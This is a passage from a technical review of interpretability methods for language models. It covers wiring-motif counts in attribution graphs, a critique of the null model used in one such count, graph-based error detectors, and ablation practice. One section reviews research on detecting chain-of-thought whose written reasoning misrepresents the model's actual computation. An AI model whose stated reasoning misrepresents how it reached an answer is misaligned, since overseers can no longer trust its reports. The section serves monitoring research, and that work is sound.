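For mapping circuits, the result shows that patterns of joint activity survive a lot of further training. But a fingerprint only needs to be stable and distinctive, and a network could be both without carrying out any computation that a researcher would recognise.

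### Skills and parts of a model

Another way to find groups is to start with human categories and look for them in the model. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, link cognitive skills to the datasets that require them, and those datasets to the blocks of model weights that matter for them, as estimated by pruning. They then remove the datasets, which leaves direct links between skills and blocks. (They call the blocks "modules" and groups of blocks "communities"; this report calls the groups "modules".) They tested Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, all from the Llama family.

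One study used the Louvain algorithm to group skills by the blocks they shared, then compared the groups with the standard categories psychologists use for people, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The groups did not match the categories, and the adjusted Rand index, the usual measure of agreement between groupings, did not improve at any level of pruning. The modules of blocks did differ in their mix of skills by more than chance would explain, so the model has some organisation, but it doesn't follow the psychologists' categories.

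Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned different sets of blocks to test whether the modules were useful. Fine-tuning only the module associated with a skill changed the weights the most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random blocks. Fine-tuning every block gave the best accuracy. They conclude that skills are distributed across the model, which they compare to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised regions depend heavily on one another.

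The evidence does not fully support the comparison with brains. Fine-tuning shows where a model can learn a task, which may not be where it already performs it. Even if random blocks can learn the task just as well, the original skill could still depend on a small group of neurons. A graph of blocks also could not have revealed a group like the "an" module, which uses six neurons spread over six layers, because each block holds millions of weights. The study is better evidence against using these particular modules for fine-tuning than against localised functions in general.

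### Clustering learned features

Researchers have done less of this work with sparse autoencoder features. One approach is to group features that are active in the same texts. Li and co-workers found "lobes" of such features, including ones for Python code, biomedical terms and French, according to *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026). Features in the same lobe also had similar directions in the model's activations.

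Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues build a separate graph for each feature. The nodes are the 30 tokens that occur most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that occur together at least three times. The researchers compare the graphs with an adapted version of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method. Each node starts with a label that reflects how often its token occurs alongside the others. In each of three rounds, a node's label changes to an average of its neighbours' labels, so it comes to reflect the wider pattern of connections. Two graphs are similar if they end up with similar counts of each label.

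They applied this to 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, and sorted the features into ten clusters. They also labelled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols or mostly letters, and measured purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. Alphabetic purity is the same measure for clusters in which letters are the most common label. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random starts:

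| Method | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Weisfeiler–Lehman graphs | 0.757 | 0.500 |
| Same graphs with shuffled labels | 0.768 | 0.584 |
| Same graphs without edges | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Counts of the most frequent tokens | 0.853 | 0.755 |
| Overlap between lists of top tokens | 0.839 | 0.658 |
| Co-occurrence counts compared directly | 0.769 | 0.729 |
| Similarity of feature directions | 0.754 | 0.000 |

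The graph method did worse on both measures than counting tokens, comparing lists of tokens, or comparing raw co-occurrence counts. It beat only the features' directions, which produced no alphabetic cluster, and even that advantage is small overall. The score of 0.754 seems to be the share of features whose tokens are mostly symbols, so putting all 2,048 features into a single cluster would have achieved it. The graph method improved on this by 0.003, or about six features.

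The edges made a difference, since the alphabetic cluster disappeared without them. But shuffling the labels raised both scores slightly, so the particular labels added nothing that this test could detect. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to counting tokens. The test somewhat favors the simpler methods, because its scoring labels come from the same top tokens that those methods count. A fairer test would measure whether features in the same cluster have similar effects on the model's output, which the study did not do.

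## Counting recurring wiring patterns

Motif analysis examines the pattern of connections among a few nodes at a time, usually three or four, regardless of which nodes they are. A pattern that appears unusually often may be a building block of the network.

This method comes from systems biology. Biologists already used "motif" for short sequences that recur in DNA and proteins. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) extended the word to patterns of connection between genes. Later that year, *Network motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) also found such patterns in food webs, nerve cells and engineered systems. The food webs had motifs in common with each other, but these differed from the motifs that the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast share.

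### The census and the z-score

The analyst first records the edges among every set of three nodes. Each pair of nodes can have no edge, an edge in one direction or edges in both, which gives 16 distinct patterns, 13 of which connect all three nodes. Stivala and Lomi (2021) point out in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* that sociologists were already making this count, called the triad census, in the 1970s. Each set of three nodes counts only under the pattern that includes every edge among them, so it counts as a feedforward loop only if A connects to B, A to C and B to C, with no edges in the opposite direction.

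The analyst next builds randomised graphs for comparison. The usual method is to pick two edges, A→B and C→D, swap their ends to give A→D and C→B, and repeat this thousands of times. This scrambles the larger patterns but keeps each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. The analyst then computes a z-score for each pattern, using the random graphs to estimate the expected count and its standard deviation. If a network has 40 feedforward loops and the random graphs average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, z is (40 − 10) / 3 = 10.

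Large networks tend to have large z-scores, so comparing networks of different sizes takes one more step. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, compare networks by their significance profiles, which divide each z-score by the overall length of the list:

SP(i) = z(i) / √(Σ z(j)²), with the sum running over all patterns

A small network with z-scores of 3 and −4 on two patterns has the same profile, 0.6 and −0.8, as a large network with z-scores of 30 and −40. The researchers found several "superfamilies" of apparently unrelated networks with very similar profiles.

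### What the feedforward loop does in a bacterium

*E. coli* has a feedforward loop that controls its use of the sugar maltose. One protein, CRP, senses a shortage of glucose, and another, MalT, senses a sugar derived from maltose. CRP acts on MalT, and both act on the genes that transport and digest maltose.

Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, use a simple model to explain what a loop like this can do when all its edges are activating. Call the first gene X, the middle one Y and the target Z, and suppose that Z needs both X and enough of Y's product. While X is active, Y's product builds up at a steady rate and decays at a rate α. It reaches the threshold T that Z requires after a time

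τ = −(1/α) ln(1 − T/Ymax)

where Ymax is the level it would eventually reach. If T is half of Ymax and α is 1 per hour, τ is 0.69 hours, or about 42 minutes. A 20-minute burst of X ends too early, and Z never switches on. But when X stops, Z loses one of its two required inputs and switches off at once. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, which makes it a persistence detector. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon, in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, describe the same behaviour as a delay that applies in only one direction. According to Kashtan and colleagues, both theory and experiments in *E. coli* support this account.

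The account depends on the signs of the edges. Each of the three edges can activate or repress, so there are eight types of loop, which Mangan and Alon set out in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*. A loop is coherent if its direct and indirect paths push the target the same way, and incoherent if they push it in opposite ways. Incoherent loops can speed up a response or turn a steady signal into a pulse. Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, counted 3,847 feedforward loops in 132 published models of gene regulation. The type with three activating edges was by far the most common, as it had been in earlier counts for *E. coli* and yeast. The rarer types matched the earlier counts less closely, and the incoherent type most common in those two organisms was the rarest of all in the models.

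The shape also has different functions in different kinds of network. Kashtan and colleagues found that loops in gene networks tend to share X and Y and have several targets, while those in the worm *C. elegans* tend to have several inputs. In electronic chips, most of the loops were fragments of a standard module that computes "exclusive or" (on when its two inputs differ), rather than persistence detectors.

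### Disputes over the biological evidence

Stivala and Lomi review a long debate among biologists about whether motifs are really significant. Genes or proteins might form triangles only because those in the same part of the cell tend to interact. Counts of different patterns also depend on each other and do not always follow the bell curve that a z-score assumes. Winkler (2015), in *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks*, finds that some correlations between counts are unavoidable because each pair of nodes belongs to many triples. He also finds that in some networks, nearly all copies of a motif cluster around a few nodes.

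Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* that comparing a count with a null model can mislead for purely combinatorial reasons. For example, if A has an edge to C and ten intermediate nodes also link A to C, that one edge takes part in ten feedforward loops. The count of ten may then reflect a single well-connected pair rather than ten separate pieces of evidence for a design principle.

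Stivala and Lomi address this problem by fitting one statistical model with a separate parameter for each pattern. The parameter for feedforward loops is positive only if the loops are more common than the other features in the model would predict. The loops passed this test in both *E. coli* and yeast, so the classic result holds up. But other features of the networks could explain the shortage of three-gene cycles.

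Neuroscientists have a similar problem because the shapes and positions of cells affect which wiring patterns are common. The software package *neuromotifs*, which accompanies a paper by Gal and colleagues, compares three-neuron patterns with random graphs that account for the neurons' geometry. In any field, an excess of a pattern is meaningful only if the null model includes every uninteresting reason for that pattern.

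### The same shape in a transformer

The feedforward loop that Lindsey and colleagues noted in the Dallas graph is coherent, but it cannot detect persistent signals as such loops can in bacteria, because an activation has no duration within one forward pass. Each unit computes its value once, after all its inputs are ready, so a signal that takes the longer path doesn't arrive late.

A loop might still require both paths to be active, but that depends on the target's threshold. Suppose the direct path contributes 3 to a feature's input and the indirect path contributes 4. The feature needs both paths if its threshold is 5, but either is enough if the threshold is 2. If the target is a logit, there is no threshold and the contributions add up, as 0.6 and 2.4 did in the earlier example of "Dallas" and "Austin". The wiring is identical in all three cases, so a motif count cannot distinguish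 them.

The ordinary workings of the residual stream also produce many feedforward loops in transformers. Whatever a unit writes to the stream stays there unless a later unit cancels it. If a later feature repeats the same information, all features after that can receive it from both. Seven features that repeat one fact, each with an edge to every later one, form 35 feedforward loops. The chain of seven "Copenhagen" features that Ameisen and colleagues found in a per-layer graph could add to a loop count in this way.

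### Motifs in weights and in attribution graphs

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zambra, Maritan and Testolin made an early attempt to count motifs in artificial networks. They studied the trained weights of multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler than transformers. Both training and the method of setting the initial weights shaped the motifs. Edges in these perceptrons join only neighbouring layers, so they can't form a feedforward loop, which needs an edge that skips a layer. The study is a useful precedent for counting motifs, but it provides no evidence about whether language models use feedforward loops.

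The largest count for language models is an unreviewed 2026 analysis by Michael J. Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning. His tool, circuit-motifs, takes attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools and data. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) present the tool as a community project and link to its code in a post on Neuronpedia's blog, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Kenney posted the results to the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies heavily on a language model. The results have therefore had little outside scrutiny, though the automatic rejection doesn't show whether they are correct. No peer-reviewed study seems to have repeated the count.

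Kenney ran a triad census on 99 graphs of 24 to 433 nodes, covering tasks such as arithmetic, code, translation and refusing dangerous requests. He compared each graph with 1,000 randomised versions. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in every graph, with a mean z-score of 25.7. Chains (A→B→C, with no edge between A and C) were more common than expected in 97% of the graphs. Patterns with reciprocal edges, which run both ways between two nodes, were less common than expected in nearly all graphs. The average profiles for different tasks were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998. One prompt gave broadly similar profiles in Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

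He also looked at individual loops. In the Dallas graph, the strongest ones extracted "state", "capital of" and "Dallas" from the prompt in the first layers, and later ones promoted "Austin". In one late loop, the direct edge suppressed the target while the indirect path promoted it. Biologists would call this loop incoherent, but he counted it with the others because the census does not take signs into account. Kenney suggests that the loops in the graph for "How do I make a bomb?" check that "make" and "bomb" occur together before the model refuses. This is his interpretation of the wiring, and he did not test it by removing anything.

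### An impossible z-score

According to the post, the random graphs preserve each node's incoming and outgoing edges and allow edges to run only from earlier layers to later ones, so neither they nor the real graphs can contain reciprocal edges or cycles. For a reciprocal pattern, the real count, the average random count and the standard deviation are all zero, so the z-score is undefined (0/0).

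Yet the post reports mean z-scores of about −15 to −17 for the five main reciprocal patterns and describes three-node cycles as depleted in 98% of the graphs. A negative z-score is possible only if the random graphs contain the pattern. The most likely explanation is that the software shuffled the edges without keeping them pointing forward. Anyone with the code can check this by counting the reciprocal edges in the random graphs it generates.

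This matters a great deal for the feedforward loops. The graph for the bomb prompt has 69 nodes and 876 edges. If edges can point either way, there are 69 × 68 = 4,692 possible edges, of which 18.7% are present. There are 52,394 ways to pick three nodes, and each triple can form a feedforward loop in six ways. Each way requires three particular edges to be present and their three reverses to be absent, so the expected number is

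52,394 × 6 × 0.187³ × 0.813³ ≈ 1,100

If edges can only point forward, there are half as many possible edges, and 37.3% of them are present. Any three nodes that are all connected then form a feedforward loop automatically, since no other triangle is possible. The expected number is

52,394 × 0.373³ ≈ 2,700

Both graphs are completely random, but the second has 2.5 times as many loops.

| Expected number | Edges point either way | Edges point forward only |
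|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal pairs | 82 | 0 |
| Three-node cycles | 370 | 0 |
| Chains | 4,800 | 4,600 |
| Feedforward loops | 1,100 | 2,700 |

(The first column uses the census rule that three nodes with extra edges don't count as a loop. If they did, it would have about 2,050 loops.)

In random graphs of the first kind, the number of loops has a standard deviation of roughly 75. A forward-only graph with otherwise random wiring would therefore get a z-score of about 22 when compared with them, while Kenney's graph scored 19.0.

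The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kenney, because his shuffle probably preserved the number of edges into and out of each node. In a forward-only graph, early nodes have mostly outgoing edges and late nodes have mostly incoming ones. Random graphs that preserve this pattern recover part of the forward order and therefore contain more feedforward loops. By a rough estimate, this reduces the excess from 2.5-fold to about 1.4-fold. A forward-only graph wired purely at random would still have around 800 more feedforward loops than its shuffled versions, so the reported z-scores can't show that language models favour these loops.

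The similarity between tasks has the same weakness. Nine of the 13 connected patterns cannot occur in an attribution graph, and a faulty null model gives them strongly negative z-scores in every graph. Suppose one graph has z-scores of 25 for loops and 10 for chains, and another has 10 and 25. Their cosine similarity on these two patterns is 0.69. Adding five reciprocal patterns that score −16 in both graphs raises it to 0.89, although the graphs are no more alike. In Kenney's own test, no two task categories were more similar than random groupings of the graphs. He did find differences between tasks in 11 of the 16 patterns, but judging by the post, he seems to have compared raw z-scores, in which case differences in graph size could be responsible.

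The chains are harder to dismiss, because the two kinds of random graph contain almost the same number of them. But the post describes this pattern first as a chain and then as one node with edges to two others. The second pattern is about twice as common in a random forward-only graph (4,600 copies against 2,400), so it matters which one the software counted.

### What a sound count would need

The sample graph contract in *A Path Already Walked* preserves the order of the layers and the density of edges between each pair of layers. For a motif count, the random graphs should also preserve the number of edges entering and leaving each node. One way to do all of this is to restrict the usual swap, replacing A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B only if A and C share a layer and B and D share a layer. Every edge would still point forward, and the number of edges between any two layers would stay the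 same. Information in a transformer also moves only forward through the text, so the nodes in each pair should share a token position too. In a small graph, these restrictions may allow so few swaps that the random versions are nearly identical to the original, and a small z-score would then mean very little.

Density between layers is worth controlling for because it can produce a large excess of loops by itself. If all 876 edges fell among 46 of the 69 nodes, a random forward-only graph would have about 9,200 loops instead of 2,700. Pruning could have a similar effect. The influence score used to prune attribution graphs sums over all paths from a node to the output, so it may favour nodes with several converging paths. Kenney varied the edge cut-off on one graph and found profile similarities between 0.84 and 0.99, but a proper check would repeat the test with the corrected null model.

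An excess of feedforward loops would be interesting if it held under this null model on most prompts, in several models, and with different dictionaries. On 21 prompts that Kenney compared in Claude Haiku, feedforward loops dominated every profile from per-layer transcoders, but chains narrowly led in 13 of the 21 profiles from cross-layer ones. Repeated features might account for the difference, and merging them before counting would test this. Changing the nodes could matter just as much. Lin and colleagues report that Neuronpedia can now draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention, which may add a step to what used to be a single edge.

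Even strong evidence that the loops occur more often than expected would not show what they do. To test whether a loop requires agreement between its direct and indirect paths, a researcher would have to block each path separately. If blocking either one switches the target off, the target needs both.

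## Reading errors from the shape of a graph

Motif counts describe a few nodes at a time, but other measures summarise a whole attribution graph, and several recent studies use them to predict when a model is wrong. The researchers build a graph for each output, reduce it to a list of numbers, and train a classifier on examples labelled right or wrong. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the graphs for wrong outputs must differ in some way from those for right ones, but it is harder to tell whether that difference is related to the error.

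### From a graph to a list of numbers

A simplified version of the Dallas graph might have five nodes: the tokens "Dallas" and "capital", a "Texas" feature in layer 6, a "say Austin" feature in layer 20, and the logit for "Austin". "Dallas" has an edge to "Texas", and "capital" has one to "say Austin". "Texas" has edges to "say Austin" and to the logit, and "say Austin" has an edge to the logit.

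| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of nodes and edges | 5 and 5 |
| Density | Edges divided by ordered pairs of nodes | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Average degree | Edges into and out of a node, averaged over nodes | 2 |
| Shortest path | Fewest edges from any token to the logit | 2 |
| Longest path | Most edges on any directed path | 3 |
| Betweenness centrality | Pairs of nodes whose shortest path runs through a given node | "Texas" 2, "say Austin" 1 |
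| Highest PageRank | Largest share of a random walker's time | 0.38 |
| Disconnected triads | Sets of three nodes with no edges among them | 1 of 10 |
| Merging triads | Sets in which two unconnected nodes both point to the third | 1 of 10 |
| Activity per layer | Number of features in each layer | 1 each in layers 6 and 20 |

"Texas" and "say Austin" each have three edges, but "Texas" has the higher betweenness because more shortest paths run through it. A node's PageRank score is the share of time a random walker spends there. The walker follows edges at random but sometimes jumps to a random node, here with the usual probability of 15%, and always jumps from a node with no outgoing edges. It spends the most time at the logit. The scores of all the nodes in a graph (five here) must add up to one, so they tend to fall as the graph grows.

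Researchers check whether influence is concentrated in a few features by computing the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the influence scores used for pruning.

### Catching wrong steps in written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect wrong steps from graphs of the model's computation, using a method they call Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a per-layer transcoder and traced one graph per step, starting from the step's last token. They then pruned each graph and gave measurements of it to a gradient boosting classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

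The researchers generated Boolean (true/false) and arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators, and took school-level word problems from the GSM8K test set. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to judge each step. For the generated problems, they also had the original model restate the simplified expression after each step, used a program to check whether its value had changed, and kept only the steps where the two results matched. The GSM8K labels came from the judge alone. On about 700 steps from the generated problems, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators 84.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% between the humans themselves. Most disagreements were about steps after the first mistake, where the arithmetic may be sound but start from a wrong number, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step.

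They compared CRV with black-box methods, which use only the output probabilities, and grey-box methods, which use the model's activations without tracing a graph. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

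| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best black-box method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| AUROC, best grey-box method | 53.6% | 69.4% | 56.5% |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| False alarms, best other method | 88.4% | 63.3% | 86.3% |
| False alarms, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

CRV beat every other method on every dataset, but it is far from usable as an error detector. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and catching 114 of them would mean flagging almost 3,700 correct steps. The Boolean score is also based on only about 50 wrong steps, because four fifths of the data was used for training. Some of the rival methods also look weak. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the step's average activations. On two of the three datasets, it worked best on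 the raw token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, so a better probe might narrow the gap.

### How much of the signal is shape

Zhao and colleagues sorted their measurements into three families and removed one family at a time on the arithmetic data. Without topology (density, paths, centrality and connectedness), AUROC fell only from 92.5% to 90.9%. It fell to 89.6% without graph size and output confidence, and to 88.3% without the influence and activation of nodes. The classifier therefore keeps most of its accuracy without the topological measures. But the families overlap, and influence scores depend on the edges, so some information about the wiring remained. The study does not include a classifier trained on topology alone, which would show how much the graph's shape can predict by itself.

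CRV's inputs include the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. In the same test, CRV kept most of its lead without these inputs, so it uses more than the model's confidence.

The classifier learned patterns that were mostly specific to one kind of problem:

| Trained on | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
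|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Two of the transfers did worse than guessing. A single classifier can learn several kinds of error if it sees examples of each, but these results give no sign of a graph shape common to errors in general.

The researchers also drew each graph at the last token before the step began. AUROC fell to 86.0% on arithmetic and 68.7% on Boolean problems, but on GSM8K it was 70.3%, slightly higher than before. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the mistake. The signal could show that the wrong operation has already been selected, or just that the problem is hard or the step comes late in the text.

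A step's position in its chain could plausibly explain CRV's lead over rival methods. Each transcoder keeps at most 128 active features per token, and the model has 32 layers, so every extra token can add as many as 4,096 active features. The total number of active features is therefore close to a count of tokens, and Zhao and colleagues show that this total differs between right and wrong steps. Because of the discarding rule, a wrong step is also always the last one kept from its chain. CRV's lead held separately for problems with five, seven and ten operators, so problem size alone cannot explain it, but none of the rival methods used only length and position.

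### Deeper graphs behind correct answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system supplies a model with passages relevant to a question. The model may still answer wrongly even when the passages contain the evidence it needs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. For each set, the researchers drew graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from LLaMA-3 8B Instruct. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct. The researchers combined the features at each token, so the edges in their graphs connect tokens.

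On all three sets, the graphs for correct answers were denser and their longest paths were longer. They also had a higher average degree, fewer disconnected triads, more merging triads, and a lower maximum PageRank. Correct answers also had more activity in roughly layers 8 to 18, while wrong answers relied more on early layers. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences. Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deeper processing that spreads more evenly over the evidence.

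There may be a duller explanation. These figures are for random forward-only graphs of 100 nodes that differ only in their number of edges:

| Measure | 10% of pairs connected | 15% of pairs connected |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Average degree | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| Disconnected triads | 73% | 61% |
| Merging triads | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The longest path grows too. So if the graphs for correct answers have more edges, five of the six measures will change as Guo and colleagues observed, even if the wiring is otherwise random. They retrieved a fixed amount of text for each question, which limits differences in input length, but the model's written reasoning could still vary in length. They did not compare correct and wrong graphs with equal numbers of nodes and edges.

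They also trained a graph neural network on the graphs themselves and the summary measures, and tested it on 250 correct and 250 wrong answers per set. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% better than that of the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer. (The figure may be relative, since elsewhere they describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%.) The network evidently uses information that the model's self-assessment misses, but a classifier given only answer length might do so too.

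### Wrong lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same measurements as CRV to code. Gemma-2-2B-it, a model with about two billion parameters, wrote solutions to basic programming problems in three languages, and GPT-4o labelled each line as right or wrong.

| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | 1,447 | 3,126 | 3,423 |
| Wrong lines | 18.4% | 38.3% | 33.2% |
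| AUROC, best method without graphs | 51.4% | 57.5% | 59.1% |
| AUROC, graph classifier trained on the same language | 79.9% | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| AUROC, graph classifier trained on another language (better of two) | 55.4% | 62.2% | 59.3% |

Transfer between languages barely matches the best method without graphs in C++ and is not far above guessing in Python, although He et al. call it robust.

The labels are a bigger problem because GPT-4o was instructed to count every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong too. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program, where the text is longer and more features are active. Suppose every program has ten lines, half the programs are entirely correct, and in the rest the first violation is equally likely on any line. A classifier using only the line number would have an AUROC of 71%, about the same as the graph classifier's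 scores for Java and C++.

The position effect might also explain why the Python score rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer internal activity in longer programs. Comparing right and wrong lines at the same position would help decide between the two explanations.

### Reasoning that misrepresents the computation

A model can reach a correct answer and still write reasoning that does not reflect how it got there. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such unfaithful reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using human-labelled examples.

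The method traces a small graph for each sentence, using only a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows. A neural network converts each small graph into a vector. These vectors become the nodes of a larger graph, with edges from each sentence to the next and to similar later ones. A second graph of the same kind represents the written reasoning. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two larger graphs, calculated by finding the best match between their nodes and adding up the remaining differences in nodes and edges.

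| Accuracy | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without graphs | 57.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| CRV | Out of memory | 68.0% | 63.0% | Out of memory |
| Distance between graphs | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The paper's ablation results appear to swap the algebra and biology scores. The gains in F1, which balances precision and recall, were smaller, between 1.4 and 4.2 points over the best earlier method. Removing either kind of edge between sentences lowered accuracy on all four datasets, so these edges in the larger graph helped. But the researchers added them using a rule for linking sentences, not by tracing influence.

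A large distance does not by itself establish that the text and the computation disagree, though the method may still be a good detector of unfaithful reasoning. Training lowers the distance for faithful examples and raises it for unfaithful ones, so a large distance means that the reasoning resembles the unfaithful training examples. The graph of the "written" reasoning is also built from the model's activations on each sentence, so both graphs describe the model's internals.

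### Which study controls for what

| Study | Model's confidence | Length and position | Graph size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, reasoning steps | Compared as a rival method and removed from the inputs | Separate results by number of operators | Node counts removed from the inputs |
| Guo and colleagues, retrieval | Compared with the model's own judgement | Fixed amount of retrieved text | No control |
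| He and colleagues, code | Compared as a rival method | Separate results by program length | No control |
| Shen and colleagues, unfaithful reasoning | Compared as a rival method | No control | Limited number of traced tokens per sentence |

None of the four papers reports results at several pruning cut-offs. This matters because a cut-off based on total influence keeps more nodes when influence is widely spread, which also changes the graph's density and path lengths. The size of a graph also depends heavily on the cut-off, as in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example. A simple control for all these problems would be to train the same classifier on token count, position, node and edge counts, and output confidence alone. If adding the topological measures still improved the classifier at several cut-offs, that would be much better evidence that shape matters.

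The amount of computation required makes such checks harder. Zhao and colleagues give no time per graph, but say CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods without graphs. Their three datasets contain about 291,000 steps, each of which needs its own graph, and they trained the transcoders on 32 H200 chips. Shen and colleagues report savings only relative to CRV. Their method needed about half the peak memory and took 68% less time on the questions about misconceptions and 47% less on algebra.

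### Predicting an error and explaining it

A classifier can predict errors from anything that reliably accompanies them, such as a long prompt. Explaining an error requires identifying the part of the computation that produced it, and changing that part should change the result.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with single features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the classifier's most important measurements showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers found a feature there they associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and got the correct answer, 147. In a second case, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer, −41.

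These cases are good evidence that multiplication features influence whether the model multiplies, but weaker evidence that the graph statistics revealed the cause of each error. A person had to interpret the features and decide how to change them, and the two cases needed opposite changes. Two examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers do not report trying random features or checking how often the same change would spoil a correct step.

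He et al. describe a similar case in a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model wrote "high = mid", which can make the program loop forever. When they suppressed one feature, which they interpret as "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct "high = mid - 1" instead.

Only Guo and colleagues tested an intervention on a whole dataset. They used 667 questions whose retrieved passages mixed useful and distracting text. In the graphs for correct answers, more influence flowed among the question's tokens, especially in the first eight layers. In the lower layers, they therefore multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In the higher layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the model's own words. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

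That is a useful gain, but the researchers diagnosed the problem and tested the remedy on the same questions, and they did not try equally large changes to attention elsewhere. The remedy was also based on the flow of influence between groups of tokens, not on density or path length, so it doesn't show whether correct answers depend on their deeper graphs. To find out, a researcher would have to cut the long paths behind a correct answer while leaving the short ones intact and see whether the answer changes.

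## Testing a map by removing its parts

A circuit map predicts which parts of a network should matter when removed, so removing parts (ablation) can prove the map wrong. The result also depends on what replaces a unit's activation, how many units the researcher removes at once, and the comparison group.

### What to put in a unit's place

The simplest replacement is zero. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends using zero when there is no second prompt to compare with. But zero isn't neutral for every unit. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, the later layers have adapted to values near 5, and 0 is as unusual for them as 10.

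Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over many prompts. If a neuron is 0 on 80% of prompts and 10 on the rest, its mean is 2, a value it never takes. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) likewise object that mean ablation inserts an activation no input produces.

A resampled replacement comes from a run on another prompt, so each unit at least gets a value it takes in practice. The method is called activation patching when the researcher chooses a second prompt that differs from the first in a particular way. A much-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The second prompt might swap the names, or use three unrelated names so that none is repeated. One attention head that helps to detect the repetition ranks second in importance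 with unrelated names, but falls outside the top 26 with swapped names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching finds only the activations that depend on the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects that the sentence needs a name would probably not show up with either choice, since all the prompts need one.

### Necessity, sufficiency and fair comparisons

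Researchers can patch in two directions. In noising, they run the normal prompt and insert an activation from the other prompt, which tests whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, they run the other prompt and insert the activation from the normal one, which tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that a circuit can pass a sufficiency test without being the smallest one that would pass. Adding idle units to a sufficient circuit usually leaves it sufficient, so passing means little unless the circuit is small. Researchers should also test the circuit on held-out prompts, because a search through thousands of candidate groups will find some that fit the original prompts by luck.

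Removing random groups of the same size as the tested group shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Ideally, the random groups also match the tested group in influence, like the shuffled modules that Shilov and colleagues used as a baseline.

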